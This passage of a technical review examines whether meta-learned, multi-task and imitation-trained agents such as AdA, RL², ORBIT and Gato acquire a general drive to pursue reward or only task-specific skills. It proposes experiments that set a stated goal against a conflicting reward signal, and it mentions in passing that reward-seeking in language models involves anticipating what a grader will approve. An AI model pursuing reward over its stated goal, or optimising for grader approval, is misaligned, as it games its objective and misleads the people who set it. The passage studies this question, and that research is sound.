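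Another of Wang and colleagues' bandits had eleven arms and allowed five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the arm that gave 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first earns 20.55 on average over the five pulls, while searching the other arms one by one earns 11. The trained agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first, giving up immediate reward to earn more later. However, the informative arm was the same in every episode, so the agent could have learned to always start with that arm and use the result to choose the next one.

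Success on a test with pictures is harder to explain as a fixed sequence of moves. The agent chose repeatedly between two pictures, one of which always earned a reward of 1 and the other −1, while their positions changed at random. The best agents chose correctly from the second trial onwards, even with pictures absent from training. They had learned to choose the same picture again if it earned 1 and to switch to the other if it earned −1.

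### The ideal learner for a family of tasks

The two-arm calculation is a simple example of Bayes-optimal behaviour. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each task it might face, and updates these probabilities after every observation. It then chooses actions that maximise its expected total reward. Earlier theory had predicted that meta-reinforcement learning, if training fully succeeded, would produce agents that behave this way and use the distribution of training tasks as their prior.

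Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared trained networks with ideal agents on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour. The networks behaved almost identically to the ideal agents. They also trained a small network to translate the internal states of one kind of agent into those of the other. Translating a trained network's states into ideal ones worked reliably, but the reverse was less accurate, probably because the trained networks kept unnecessary details. For example, an ideal predictor of coin tosses needs only the number of heads and tails, while a network may also store their order.

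The evidence from internal states is weaker for the bandits, where even untrained networks had states that translated well. The match in behaviour is more convincing, and it means an agent can come close to being the best possible reward maximiser for its family of tasks.

But the prior limits what such an agent can learn. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, so they don't behave differently just because a situation is unlike anything in training. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to their own lack of knowledge.

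Training on reward can also produce an agent that earns less than it could. On bandits with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the RL² agent of Duan and colleagues earned 439 on average, while the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems, earned 464. When they instead trained the same network to copy the Gittins method, it did as well as the method itself, so the network was capable of the better procedure but training on reward hadn't produced it.

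### AdA and the hidden rules

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* applied meta-reinforcement learning to a much larger set of tasks. Its agent, AdA, trained in XLand 2.0, which keeps the original XLand's goal formulas and adds production rules. When a rule's condition becomes true, the objects in the condition disappear and new ones appear. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube. A wrong combination can destroy an object the player needs.

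The task designer can hide an entire rule, so that the player knows only that it exists. The designer can instead hide one object wherever it appears in the rules, or hide the relation in a condition. With the relation hidden, the player might know that the sphere and the cube must be in some relation, but not whether it is *near*.

AdA had between one and six trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each training task. Its largest pool contained 25 billion tasks, made from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. As in the original XLand, random sampling worked poorly and filtering the tasks helped. Prioritised level replay worked better still. It kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible. The estimate of this shortfall was based on the final trial, so the method favoured tasks on which AdA could still improve after practice.

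AdA's memory is a Transformer, a network with direct access to stored records of earlier steps. A recurrent network, which compresses its past into a single running state, failed to adapt in this world unless it also had such access. The largest Transformers also needed distillation from a smaller agent at the start of training. Without it, a network with 265 million Transformer parameters did worse than one with 23 million.

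The team tested AdA on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. Extra trials, up to 13, improved its score on more than 80% of them, with the largest gain between the first trial and the second. After eight trials it scored nearly as well as a version of AdA that had trained on the test tasks. In one task, AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the right combination or destroyed something it needed. In later trials it collected the right objects more quickly. DeepMind calls this exploration "hypothesis-driven", although an agent that tried untested pairs until one worked would look much the same.

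DeepMind also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks. Both improved with practice, and AdA improved at least as fast on most tasks. The people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the rates of improvement are more informative than the absolute scores. AdA solved one task that people couldn't, probably because it required precise control. People solved the Spacer Tool task, which requires using one object to move another, but AdA didn't. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so this failure fits the view that success depends on similarity to training.

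The team also varied the number of training tasks, which the 2021 study had not done. Agents trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents of the same size trained on 200 million. The difference was greater for the larger network and on the tasks where the agents were weakest. As with Procgen's levels, both views can explain this gain, because the test tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks.

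How long AdA kept improving also depended on its training. Agents trained with at most six trials stopped improving after about 13. Agents trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory could keep improving for over 30 minutes. Lengthening the memory alone didn't help, because the agent hadn't practiced using it in training. This suggests that AdA learned a procedure fitted to the length of its training episodes more than a general drive to maximize reward.

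AdA did learn from demonstrations, which its training hadn't included. DeepMind let an expert agent control AdA's body in the first trial while AdA's memory recorded what happened. AdA then did better than it would have without the demonstration, though not as well as the expert.

These results show that AdA can infer how an unfamiliar world works. They provide much less evidence about whether it can infer a goal, because AdA receives the goal formula as an input. If the goal is to make a purple cube, the agent has to find out which objects produce one, but it doesn't have to find out that it should make one. It also receives its previous reward. During training, this reward always agreed with the formula, so an agent that aimed to satisfy the formula would have behaved the same as one that aimed to earn reward.

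### When reward is the only clue

Other agents have to discover their goal from reward alone. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used Dark Room, a 9-by-9 grid where the agent sees only its own coordinates. One unmarked square gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends on it. After 20 steps the agent returns to the centre and has to remember where the reward was. A harder version hides a key and a door, which gives 6,561 possible tasks.

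Algorithm Distillation trains the final agent to imitate recorded behaviour rather than to earn reward. It first runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and records the algorithm's whole history, from its early mistakes to its eventual success. It then trains a Transformer on these histories by behaviour cloning, with earlier trials and their rewards included in the input. Because the histories show an algorithm that is still learning, the Transformer has to capture how that algorithm improves in order to predict its later actions.

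With its weights fixed, the trained network learned new tasks by trial and error. It matched RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of it in a 3D water maze with a hidden platform. A network trained only on expert play failed to learn in most of these tests. The network's memory had to span two to four trials for it to learn nearly as well as possible.

So an agent can get better at earning reward even if its own training never rewarded it for doing so. The original algorithm responded to reward, and the Transformer learned to respond similarly. Improvement within an episode is not enough to show that training selected an agent for pursuing reward.

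In another experiment, which bears more directly on the question, Laskin and colleagues gave agents 100 pulls on a ten-armed bandit. The reward was on the odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and on the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing. An agent that pursued reward wherever it was should have searched until it found the good arm. RL², which had been trained to maximise reward, did well on bandits like those in training but failed when the pattern was reversed. Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB, the method it had copied.

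UCB chooses the arm with the highest average reward so far plus a bonus of c√(2 log t / T_i), where t is the number of pulls so far, T_i is the number of pulls on arm i, and c sets the size of the bonus. An arm's bonus grows while it goes unpulled, so UCB tries every arm, odd or even. Algorithm Distillation probably succeeded because it learned this behaviour from UCB. RL² had learned to favour odd arms, which was useful in training. If 5% of its training bandits had a good even arm, a Bayes-optimal agent should still have found such an arm within 100 pulls, so the failure of RL² looks more like a habit than like correct inference from a misleading prior.

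### New robots' tasks and new games

Recent methods generalize further beyond their training tasks. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) trained agents on simulated robot-arm tasks and tested them on kinds of task they had not trained on. METTA succeeded on more than half of these tests, far more than RL² did. Its memory is a small network whose weights keep changing while the agent acts.

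METTA could see the coordinates of its goal in the tests on new kinds of task, so those tests don't show that it can find hidden goals in such tasks. Najar and colleagues also tested hidden goals in familiar kinds of task. Switching off the changes to the memory network made little difference when the goal was visible, but it greatly reduced success in a maze and a pushing task where the agent had to find the goal from experience. On the pushing task, success was still lower after 25 trials. Inferring a hidden goal thus seems to rely more on the memory than working out which task the agent faces when the goal is visible.

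*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to language models. The method, ORBIT, trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Each model attempted a task three times, with its earlier attempts left in context, and earned reward for the number of successes. Lin and colleagues then tested the models on mazes and on Mastermind, a game of guessing a hidden sequence. They compared ORBIT with reinforcement learning that used the same training games but rewarded each attempt separately.

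| Qwen3-8B | Maze, third attempt | Mastermind, third attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Single-attempt training | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

The 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, and larger models gained most on the third attempt. ORBIT's advantage on Mastermind is striking, especially since Lin and colleagues report that PAPRIKA, a 2025 method, succeeded only 2% of the time. But Mastermind resembles Wordle, which was in the training set, because both require the player to deduce a hidden sequence from feedback on guesses. On mazes, which are less like the training games, ORBIT led single-attempt training by only ten percentage points.

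Lin and colleagues also counted how many new maze positions the models visited after failing. On the second attempt, the original model visited 1.6 new positions on average, the single-attempt model 4.1 and ORBIT 4.7. Most of the increase therefore came from ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts. ORBIT's main addition may have been to teach the model to use what it had found.

The maze prompt instructed these models to reach the goal in as few turns as possible, and they were also instructed to use information from earlier attempts, so they didn't have to infer their task from reward. ORBIT shows that a language model can get better at learning to achieve a stated goal in an unfamiliar game. As with AdA, the uncertainty is mainly about the world rather than the goal.

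There is no basic obstacle to one network estimating reward in several domains. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *One for All*, proved that a Transformer with fixed weights can improve an estimate V(s) of the future reward from state s by repeating the update

V_{m+1}(s) = V_m(s) + α Σ_t [ r_t + γV_m(s_{t+1}) − V_m(s_t) ] κ(s_t, s)

The expression in square brackets is the error in the estimate at a state the agent has visited. The function κ measures how similar that state is to s, so each error changes the estimates for similar states most. The same weights can work in different domains if one measure of similarity suits them all. But He and colleagues constructed the weights by hand, so the proof doesn't show that training would find them. The proof also covers only estimating the results of a fixed policy, whereas pursuing reward requires using such estimates to choose better actions.

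In earlier experiments by Kirsch and colleagues, a Transformer trained on tasks with one simulated body, called Ant, adapted to others, including a pole balanced on a cart. This is promising evidence of transfer, but the bandit with odd and even arms is a reason not to assume that a procedure that works in new tasks is a general search for reward.

### Paying for the wrong object

So far, inference within a known family of tasks explains these agents' behavior better than a general pursuit of reward. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, warn that without precise definitions and measures it is hard to tell how far the emerging abilities of large models are genuine meta-learning. The same caution applies to calling these models reward-seeking. In large language models, reward-seeking also involves expectations about what a grader will approve, whereas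 a bandit agent can return to an arm that gave reward without any idea of a grader.

An experiment with an agent like AdA could distinguish following a goal from following reward. The goal formula would specify being near a purple sphere, but the reward input would be 1 only when the agent was near a yellow pyramid. Both objects would be easy to reach, and the pyramid would lie on the way to the sphere so that the agent would discover the reward. Training must not have included such conflicts, since they would teach the agent which signal to follow.

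In later trials, an agent with goal-conditioned competence should keep going to the purple sphere, while one that follows reward should move to the pyramid and stay there. But moving to the pyramid could still mean that the agent had inferred a familiar goal and treated the formula as wrong. The researchers would therefore need to repeat the test with a reward for something that no training task had rewarded, such as keeping two objects moving in a circle. They would first have to check that the agent was physically able to do this, and then make sure it received the reward at least once. If it learned to keep the objects circling about as quickly as it had learned to stay near the pyramid, that would be strong evidence that it pursues whatever earns reward. If it learned only the familiar goal, its apparent pursuit of reward would depend on recognising the kind of goal that training had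 rewarded.

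## Do tasks help or hinder each other inside one network?

If an agent has one procedure for reaching goals, tasks that improve it should also make the agent better at other tasks. If the agent instead learns a separate skill for each task, the skills must share a limited number of weights, so adding tasks should eventually make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. Researchers look for this effect by comparing one network trained on many tasks with separate networks trained on one task each. The comparison may show whether tasks share a way of pursuing goals, but not whether the goals are the agent's own, because an agent could use the same procedure to follow instructions.

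### How a step on one task changes another

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on task i, which is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest. A training step on task i changes the weights by −ηg_i, where η is small. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on task j by

ΔL_j ≈ −η g_i · g_j

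The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If the sum is positive, practice on task i also improves task j. If it is negative, practice on task i raises the loss on task j, which is called gradient interference.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and the gradients for its two tasks are g₁ = (3, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3. Ordinary training adds the gradients to get (2, 1) and moves the weights in the opposite direction. With a small learning rate η, the loss on task 1 falls by about 6η, but the loss on task 2 rises by about η.

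Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced a method called PCGrad that removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them. Whenever g_i · g_j is negative, it replaces g_i with

g_i − (g_i · g_j / |g_j|²) g_j

In the example, g₁ becomes (1.5, 1.5) and g₂ becomes (0, 1). The network then steps against their sum, (1.5, 2.5), which lowers the loss on task 1 by 4.5η and on task 2 by η.

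Conflict between gradients does not always do damage. A very small step along their plain sum still lowers the total loss more than any other step of the same length. Yu and colleagues expect serious harm when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the curvature makes the dominant task improve less, and the other task worsen more, than their gradients alone would predict. PCGrad fails when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because it removes both and the network stops learning.

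The difference in size matters even without curvature. If we shrink g₁ to the length of g₂, it becomes about (1.41, 0), and the sum is (0.41, 1). Both losses now fall by about 0.59η, with no projection at all. The same holds for any two gradients of equal length, since g₁ · (g₁ + g₂) = |g₁|²(1 + cos φ), where φ is the angle between them, and this is never negative. (With many tasks, a majority can still outvote one.)

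### Games that pay in different currencies

Drexler pointed to Atari scores as a case where researchers had to keep rescaling rewards. Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, measured how much this matters, starting from a method called IMPALA. Reward scales the changes to the network's weights, so a game that gives thousands of points changes them far more than one that gives ten. Developers often clip rewards to a small range, but a game with frequent rewards still affects the weights more than one with rare rewards.

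PopArt keeps a running mean μ_i and spread σ_i of the total reward G in each game, and trains on (G − μ_i)/σ_i instead of G. It also adjusts the network's last layer so that changes in μ_i and σ_i don't alter the network's existing predictions. In the scores below, 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's performance.

| One agent trained on | IMPALA | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, clipped rewards (median) | 59.7% | 110.7% |
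| 57 Atari games, original rewards (median) | 0.3% | 107.0% |
| 30 levels of DeepMind Lab, a 3D world (mean) | 60.6% | 73.5% |

The 57 games could share a network once their rewards were on a common scale, so the 0.3% result didn't mean they were too different to do so. However, the 107% result doesn't show that the games share a procedure for reaching goals. The policy had to identify the game from the screen, and since Atari games look very different, each game's screen could have triggered a separate routine.

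### Fifty tasks for one robot arm

*Meta-World* (2019) introduced 50 tasks with more in common. A simulated robot arm has to combine reaching, pushing and grasping to do things like open a drawer or press a button. The MT10 benchmark uses 10 of these tasks, and MT50 uses all 50. As *Meta-World+* (2025) explains, both test the agent on the tasks it trained on, so they measure how well one network can learn many tasks together, not whether the agent can do new ones.

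Yu and colleagues trained an ordinary network on two benchmarks, MT10 and MT50, and it learned fewer than half of the tasks in each. Separate agents, one for each task, learned all of MT10 and about 70% of MT50. A single network trained with PCGrad did as well as the separate agents, and needed about 2 million fewer steps of practice on MT10 and 15 million fewer on MT50. Training on many tasks together seemed to hinder learning by default, and to help it once PCGrad had removed the conflict between tasks.

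Kurin, De Palma and colleagues got similar results without removing any conflicts in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022). They simply added up the tasks' losses, but they also stored more past experience, penalised large weights and normalised the rewards. Neither PCGrad nor the other special methods did significantly better. An MT50 run took about 15 hours with the simple sum and over a week with PCGrad. They also proved that PCGrad amounts to rescaling the tasks' losses, partly at random when there are more than two tasks. This randomness can itself reduce overfitting, so PCGrad's success is weak evidence that conflict was the problem.

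Other researchers had designed networks that send different tasks through different parts. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) compared three such designs with a plain network of the same size, and the plain network did as well or better. They then shrank the plain network's actor and critic separately. The critic, which estimates future reward, needed its full size, but the actor, which chooses the movements, could be much smaller with little loss in performance. Since only the actor is needed after training, whatever the agent uses to perform ten tasks fits into a fairly small network. The agent may have learned a shared procedure, or ten short tasks with frequent rewards may not need a large network.

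McLean and colleagues also counted dormant neurons, units that contribute almost nothing. Their largest networks had many after training on 10 tasks and almost none after training on 50. They see this as a benefit of variety, because a network with active neurons can keep learning. We would also expect this result if each task needed some neurons of its own.

### Does adding tasks help?

Size also reduces interference directly. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) found in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* that gradient conflicts became rarer as they enlarged the critic. Across 283 tasks in several benchmarks, their shared BRC agents matched or beat agents trained on one task each. They also trained BRC on 3, 6 or 9 tasks with the same simulated humanoid. Training on more tasks improved performance on the three tasks common to all the runs and, after further training, on three new tasks.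 But each task came with its own million steps of practice, so the nine-task agent also had three times as much practice at keeping its balance as the three-task agent.

*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gain with the total number of steps held fixed. Its agent, EZ-M, uses a learned world model to search through possible actions. EZ-M's average score on eight humanoid tasks rose as the number of tasks trained together increased from one to four to nine.

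Results on Atari are more mixed. In *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), a single agent for 26 games had a higher mean score than 26 specialists but a lower median. This suggests large gains on a few games and little or no gain on a typical one.

The clearest evidence that tasks interfere with each other comes from *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which trained Transformers to copy recorded behaviour on up to 160 simulated control tasks. With 173 million parameters, the average score was 88 on 10 tasks, 76 on 80 and 72 on 160. Enlarging the network beyond about 20 million parameters hardly helped, but dividing the tasks into small groups and training a separate expert module on each group did. Adding experts without this separation brought only marginal gains. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) also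 reports better Atari scores from adding experts, each of which then has fewer tasks to handle.

Kong and colleagues blame gradient conflict for the drop in scores, because the average cosine similarity between each task's gradient and the combined gradient fell as they added tasks. But this measure falls with more tasks even when none of them conflict. If N gradients have equal length and are all at right angles, so that no task affects any other, the similarity is 1/√N, which is 0.32 for 10 tasks and 0.08 for 160. The drop in similarity therefore doesn't explain why scores dropped.

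Copying from recordings may be part of the problem. Nauman and colleagues tested their agent on 80 tasks with 12 different robot bodies, and it did nearly 20% better when it practised the tasks itself than when it learned from recordings. So whether tasks help each other depends not only on how many there are, but also on how the agent learns, how large the critic is and whether the tasks share a body.

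### Shared physics, shared features

Liu and colleagues have an explanation for helpful transfer that doesn't involve shared goal pursuit. One task may require turning left and another turning right, but turning left has the same result in both. A world model can therefore learn physics once and use it for every task. Suppose learning the physics takes 1,000 units of practice and learning each task's rewards takes another 50. Ten tasks would take 1,500 units with a shared model, and 10,500 if the agent had to relearn the physics for each.

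The second figure assumes that an agent without a world model shares nothing between tasks, and BRC is a counterexample. Liu and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that tasks have conflicting gradients when they need different actions in the same state. Whether the gradients conflict depends on whether the network uses its goal input. Suppose a robot's preference for turning left is a + bz, where a and b are weights and z is +1 for the instruction "left" and −1 for "right". Practice on "left" raises both weights, while practice on "right" lowers a and raises b. The two gradients have opposite signs for a and the same sign for b, so if they are the same size their dot product is zero. If the robot ignores the instruction, it has only a, and the two gradients point in opposite directions.

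Tasks can interfere with each other because the network hasn't yet learned to read its instructions, or because one task gives larger rewards than another. Neither cause shows whether the finished agent has a general procedure for reaching goals.

Helpful transfer also does not require planning, as a comparison on a much larger set of tasks shows. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2025) presented a benchmark of 200 tasks and Newt, an agent that learns a world model. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Newt with MR.Q. During training, MR.Q also learns to predict what will follow its actions, but it never uses these predictions to plan. They only shape its features, the internal description of the scene it uses to choose actions.

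MR.Q learned faster than Newt on the 200 tasks, and the two finished with similar scores. On 28 held-out tasks, MR.Q scored 0.13 before further training and 0.62 after 200,000 steps of practice on each task, while Newt went from 0.09 to 0.55. These scores show that an agent can transfer without planning at least as well as one that plans. Both agents had trained on the other tasks first, so we can't tell from the scores how much that training helped. The low initial scores suggest that the agents had learned useful features but still had to learn how to use them.

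The same ambiguity affects the XLand agents. They learned hand-made tasks far faster than networks trained from scratch, but they could already see, move and use XLand's physics.

### Giving every agent the same eyes and hands

To isolate a shared procedure, researchers would have to remove these other sources of transfer. They could first train a robot's vision, its basic movements and its predictions of what each movement does, and then freeze those parts. Only the part that decides what to do would keep learning, so any further transfer would have to come from that part.

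Researchers would train two copies of this part of the network in the same rooms, with the same objects, movements and amount of reward. For one copy, a practised routine would always work, such as carrying the cup straight to the sink. The other would face a different obstacle on the way to the sink each time. Both would then learn a box puzzle in which one bolt has to slide back before another can move. The copy that practised with obstacles should need less practice on the puzzle if obstacles teach a general way of reaching goals, and about as much as the other copy if they teach only more skills. An untrained copy would provide a baseline. The researchers would also need to normalise rewards and repeat the test with larger networks, to avoid mistaking training problems for competition between skills.

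A stricter version would freeze the whole network and change only its task embedding, the list of numbers that specifies the task. Nauman and colleagues tried this with a simulated hand that had learned to manipulate 85 shapes. They tested embeddings from those shapes on 29 new objects and kept the best one for each, using only 300 steps of experience. The hand succeeded more than 90% of the time. New shapes probably require much the same finger movements as old ones, so a reusable skill is enough to explain this result, but it would not explain a frozen network solving the bolt puzzle.

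### Three thousand environments

The largest recent collection of tasks in one network is much further from such a controlled test. Kulak (2026), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models*, gathered environments from 146 public software libraries, covering robot arms, drones, driving, trading, stock control and video games. Kulak trained separate agents on each environment for 3 million steps and kept the agents that succeeded. A single Transformer, LDM-v0, then learned by behaviour cloning to predict these agents' actions from the history of observations, actions and rewards.

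LDM-v0 trained on about 3,000 environments. It matched the separate agents on roughly 1,000 of them and reached at least 80% of their performance on more than 1,600. Increasing its size from 32 million to 308 million parameters helped substantially, but 736 million brought little more. (The largest model also trained on smaller batches, because of memory limits.)

So one network can hold a very large number of behaviours. It is harder to tell whether the tasks helped each other, because Kulak didn't train the same Transformer on fewer environments. The shortfall on the remaining environments could come from interference, or from the usual difficulty of copying a demonstrator without drifting into unfamiliar situations. Some of the libraries also contain many closely related tasks, so the 3,000 environments include fewer than 3,000 distinct problems.

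The network is also large enough for a collection of skills. It has about 100,000 parameters per environment, while a policy for a simple control task can work with about 5,000. Kulak leaves open whether LDM-v0 learned strategies that transfer or mainly behaviours specific to each environment, because the evaluation covered only environments it was trained on. Kulak has already collected about 12,000 others, so it should be fairly easy to test the model on some of those.

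## Can copying demonstrations produce goal pursuit?

Gato, SIMA 1 and LDM-v0 learned to act by copying demonstrations. Their training didn't reward them for reaching goals, but the people and programs they copied were usually pursuing goals. An agent trained this way might learn the demonstrator's way of pursuing goals, or only the actions that tend to accompany it.

Written as a loss to be minimised, the behaviour-cloning objective is

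L = −E[ log π(a | h, g) ]

averaged over the demonstrator's recorded actions. A step costs about 0.1 if the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The consequences of an action don't enter the formula, so a slip that wastes a second can cost as much as one that breaks the cup.

### Small mistakes over long episodes

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a copier's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as

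J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J is the expected total penalty over an episode, with each step adding a penalty between 0 and 1. π* is the demonstrator, T is the number of steps, and ε is how often the copy departs from the demonstrator in situations the demonstrator visits.

Errors can grow with the square of the episode's length when an agent that copies demonstrations can't recover from its mistakes. Suppose a household robot makes one mistake per thousand steps and, after its first mistake, stays lost until the episode ends. On average, it spends 4 steps lost in a 90-step episode and 307 in a 900-step episode. If it always got back on course within three steps, it would spend fewer than three of the 900 steps lost on average.

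Skilled demonstrators rarely make mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger as a remedy. The copy acts, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the copy then trains on the old and new examples together, without any reward. If the expert could recover quickly from the copy's mistakes, the bound on how much worse the copy performs than the expert grows in proportion to T instead of T².

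The bound describes the worst case. An imitating agent that had inferred the demonstrator's goal might recover from its mistakes even if no demonstration had shown it how.

### Instructions, outcomes and scores

Developers commonly put a goal into the copier's input in one of three ways. They can attach an instruction to each recording, as the SIMA team did. They can relabel each step with a situation that occurred later in the same recording, as in hindsight learning. Or they can label each recording with its score and then ask the trained agent for a high score.

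The last two methods can use clumsy recordings, but they also train the agent to copy roundabout routes, and only on combinations of situation and goal that occurred within one recording.

### From A to E

Suppose one recording shows a route from A through B to C, and another shows a route from D through B to E. The developers then ask the agent to go from A to E.

If the recorded journeys are A to B to C and D to B to E, labelling them with outcomes produces examples of how to get from A to B or C, from D to B or E, and from B to C or E. An agent trained on these examples would know how to reach E from B. But no example starts at A with E as the goal, so the loss doesn't constrain what the agent does in that case. More recordings of the same two journeys would not add the missing example.

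Temporal-difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods, can connect the two recordings. It estimates the value of a situation from the estimated value of the next one. Let V(s, g) be the value of being at s when the goal is g, with V(E, E) = 1 and a discount of 0.9 per step. The second recording gives V(B, E) = 0.9. In the first, B follows A, so V(A, E) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and going to B is a good move. Researchers call joining separate experiences in this way stitching.

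*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) tested copiers that take a desired outcome or score as input, using new datasets that actually left such pairs out. The copiers failed to stitch even with abundant data. Adding artificial examples improved their performance by up to 2.5 times. In the A-to-E case, the program would find that both recordings pass through B and relabel the step from A to B with the goal E. It needs a measure of distance to determine whether two situations are close enough to join. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) instead trains the copier to maximise its probability of reaching the goal, which moves it closer to reinforcement learning.

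But stitching may not need temporal-difference learning. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid, then tested them on diagonal moves. They also trained agents with some boxes already in place and tested them with none in place. Agents that learned values only from the results of whole episodes could also stitch, and enlarging the critic helped more than switching to temporal-difference learning. Performance on the diagonal moves fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. Because these agents practised and learned values, the result doesn't show that a larger agent trained by copying would stitch, but it makes it risky to assume that small copiers' failures would persist at larger scale.

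### Mistaking its own choices for evidence

A copier can also go wrong when the demonstrator knew something the copier doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize.

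Now the model has to choose. It picks box 1 at random and treats its own choice as if the expert had made it:

P(prize in 1 | opened 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model now assigns a probability of one to getting a prize, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The model should treat the results of its actions as evidence, but not the actions themselves.

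Their second example is a bandit with five arms. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. When a deluded copy pulls arm 3, the odds it gives to arm 3 being the best, compared with any one other arm, rise sixfold, because an expert pulls the best arm six times as often. If the pull then gives no reward, the odds should fall to a third, so a failed pull still doubles them overall. In one of three sample runs, the copy pulled arm 3 on 19 of 20 turns and got only five rewards, although arm 1 was the best. When the model did not treat its own choices as evidence, all three runs settled on arm 1.

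Asking for a high score can have a similar effect. Suppose the recorded demonstrators took one minute to make tea when the kettle was already full and three minutes when it was empty, and only they knew which it was. A robot asked for tea in one minute will switch the kettle on immediately, because everyone who finished in a minute did so. It treats the request as evidence that the kettle is full.

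More data and larger networks don't remove this bias, which distinguishes it from compounding error. An expert can remove it by supplying the right action during the agent's own attempts, as in DAgger. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered the general problem unsolved for agents trained only on recordings. The bias is negligible when the agent can see whatever the demonstrator knew, and a clear instruction often supplies the most important part of that knowledge.

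Delusion can make a copier look as if it has an intrinsic goal. A robot trained to copy demonstrations might pick up a cup by chance when given a blank instruction. People who picked up cups in the demonstrations were usually taking them to the sink, so the robot carries on to the sink, and each step makes it more likely to continue. This looks goal-directed, but on the next run the robot might pick up a plate and act just as consistently on that. An agent with a goal of its own should keep returning to the same outcome across runs.

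### Gato

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained Gato on 604 tasks, of which 596 involved control. Gato is a Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to control a real robot arm in real time. The team turned text, image patches, joint positions and button presses into one long sequence of tokens, and trained the network to minimise

L = −Σ_l m_l log p(s_l | s_1, …, s_{l−1})

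Here s_l is the token at position l, and m_l is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else. Gato was therefore never trained to predict the observations that followed an action. It could have learned how its environments work, but only as far as this helped it predict the next action.

Most of the control recordings came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, and the team found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of the expert's level. Because many tasks look alike, Gato also needed a way to tell which one to do. The team therefore began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode of the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode and showed something close to the finished result. In the control tests, the team prompted Gato with a successful demonstration, which also reduces self-delusion.

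Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three-quarters, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist's score. It reached the human average on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari reached it on 44, so sharing the network with other tasks seems to have reduced Gato's Atari performance.

Gato had been trained on all of these tasks. To test it on new ones, Reed and colleagues left four tasks out, trained smaller versions with 364 million parameters on different parts of the data, and fine-tuned each version on a few demonstrations of the new task.

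| Held-out task | Which earlier training helped |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All data helped most, then data from similar tasks; text and images alone didn't help |
| Assembly with a robot arm | The same order, with smaller differences; text and images alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Data from the same 3D world was enough; text and images also helped |
| Atari Boxing | None; a new network did better |

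Earlier training helped when the new task resembled the old ones in what the agent saw or did, as the skills view predicts. It did not help with Boxing, which looks unlike the other data.

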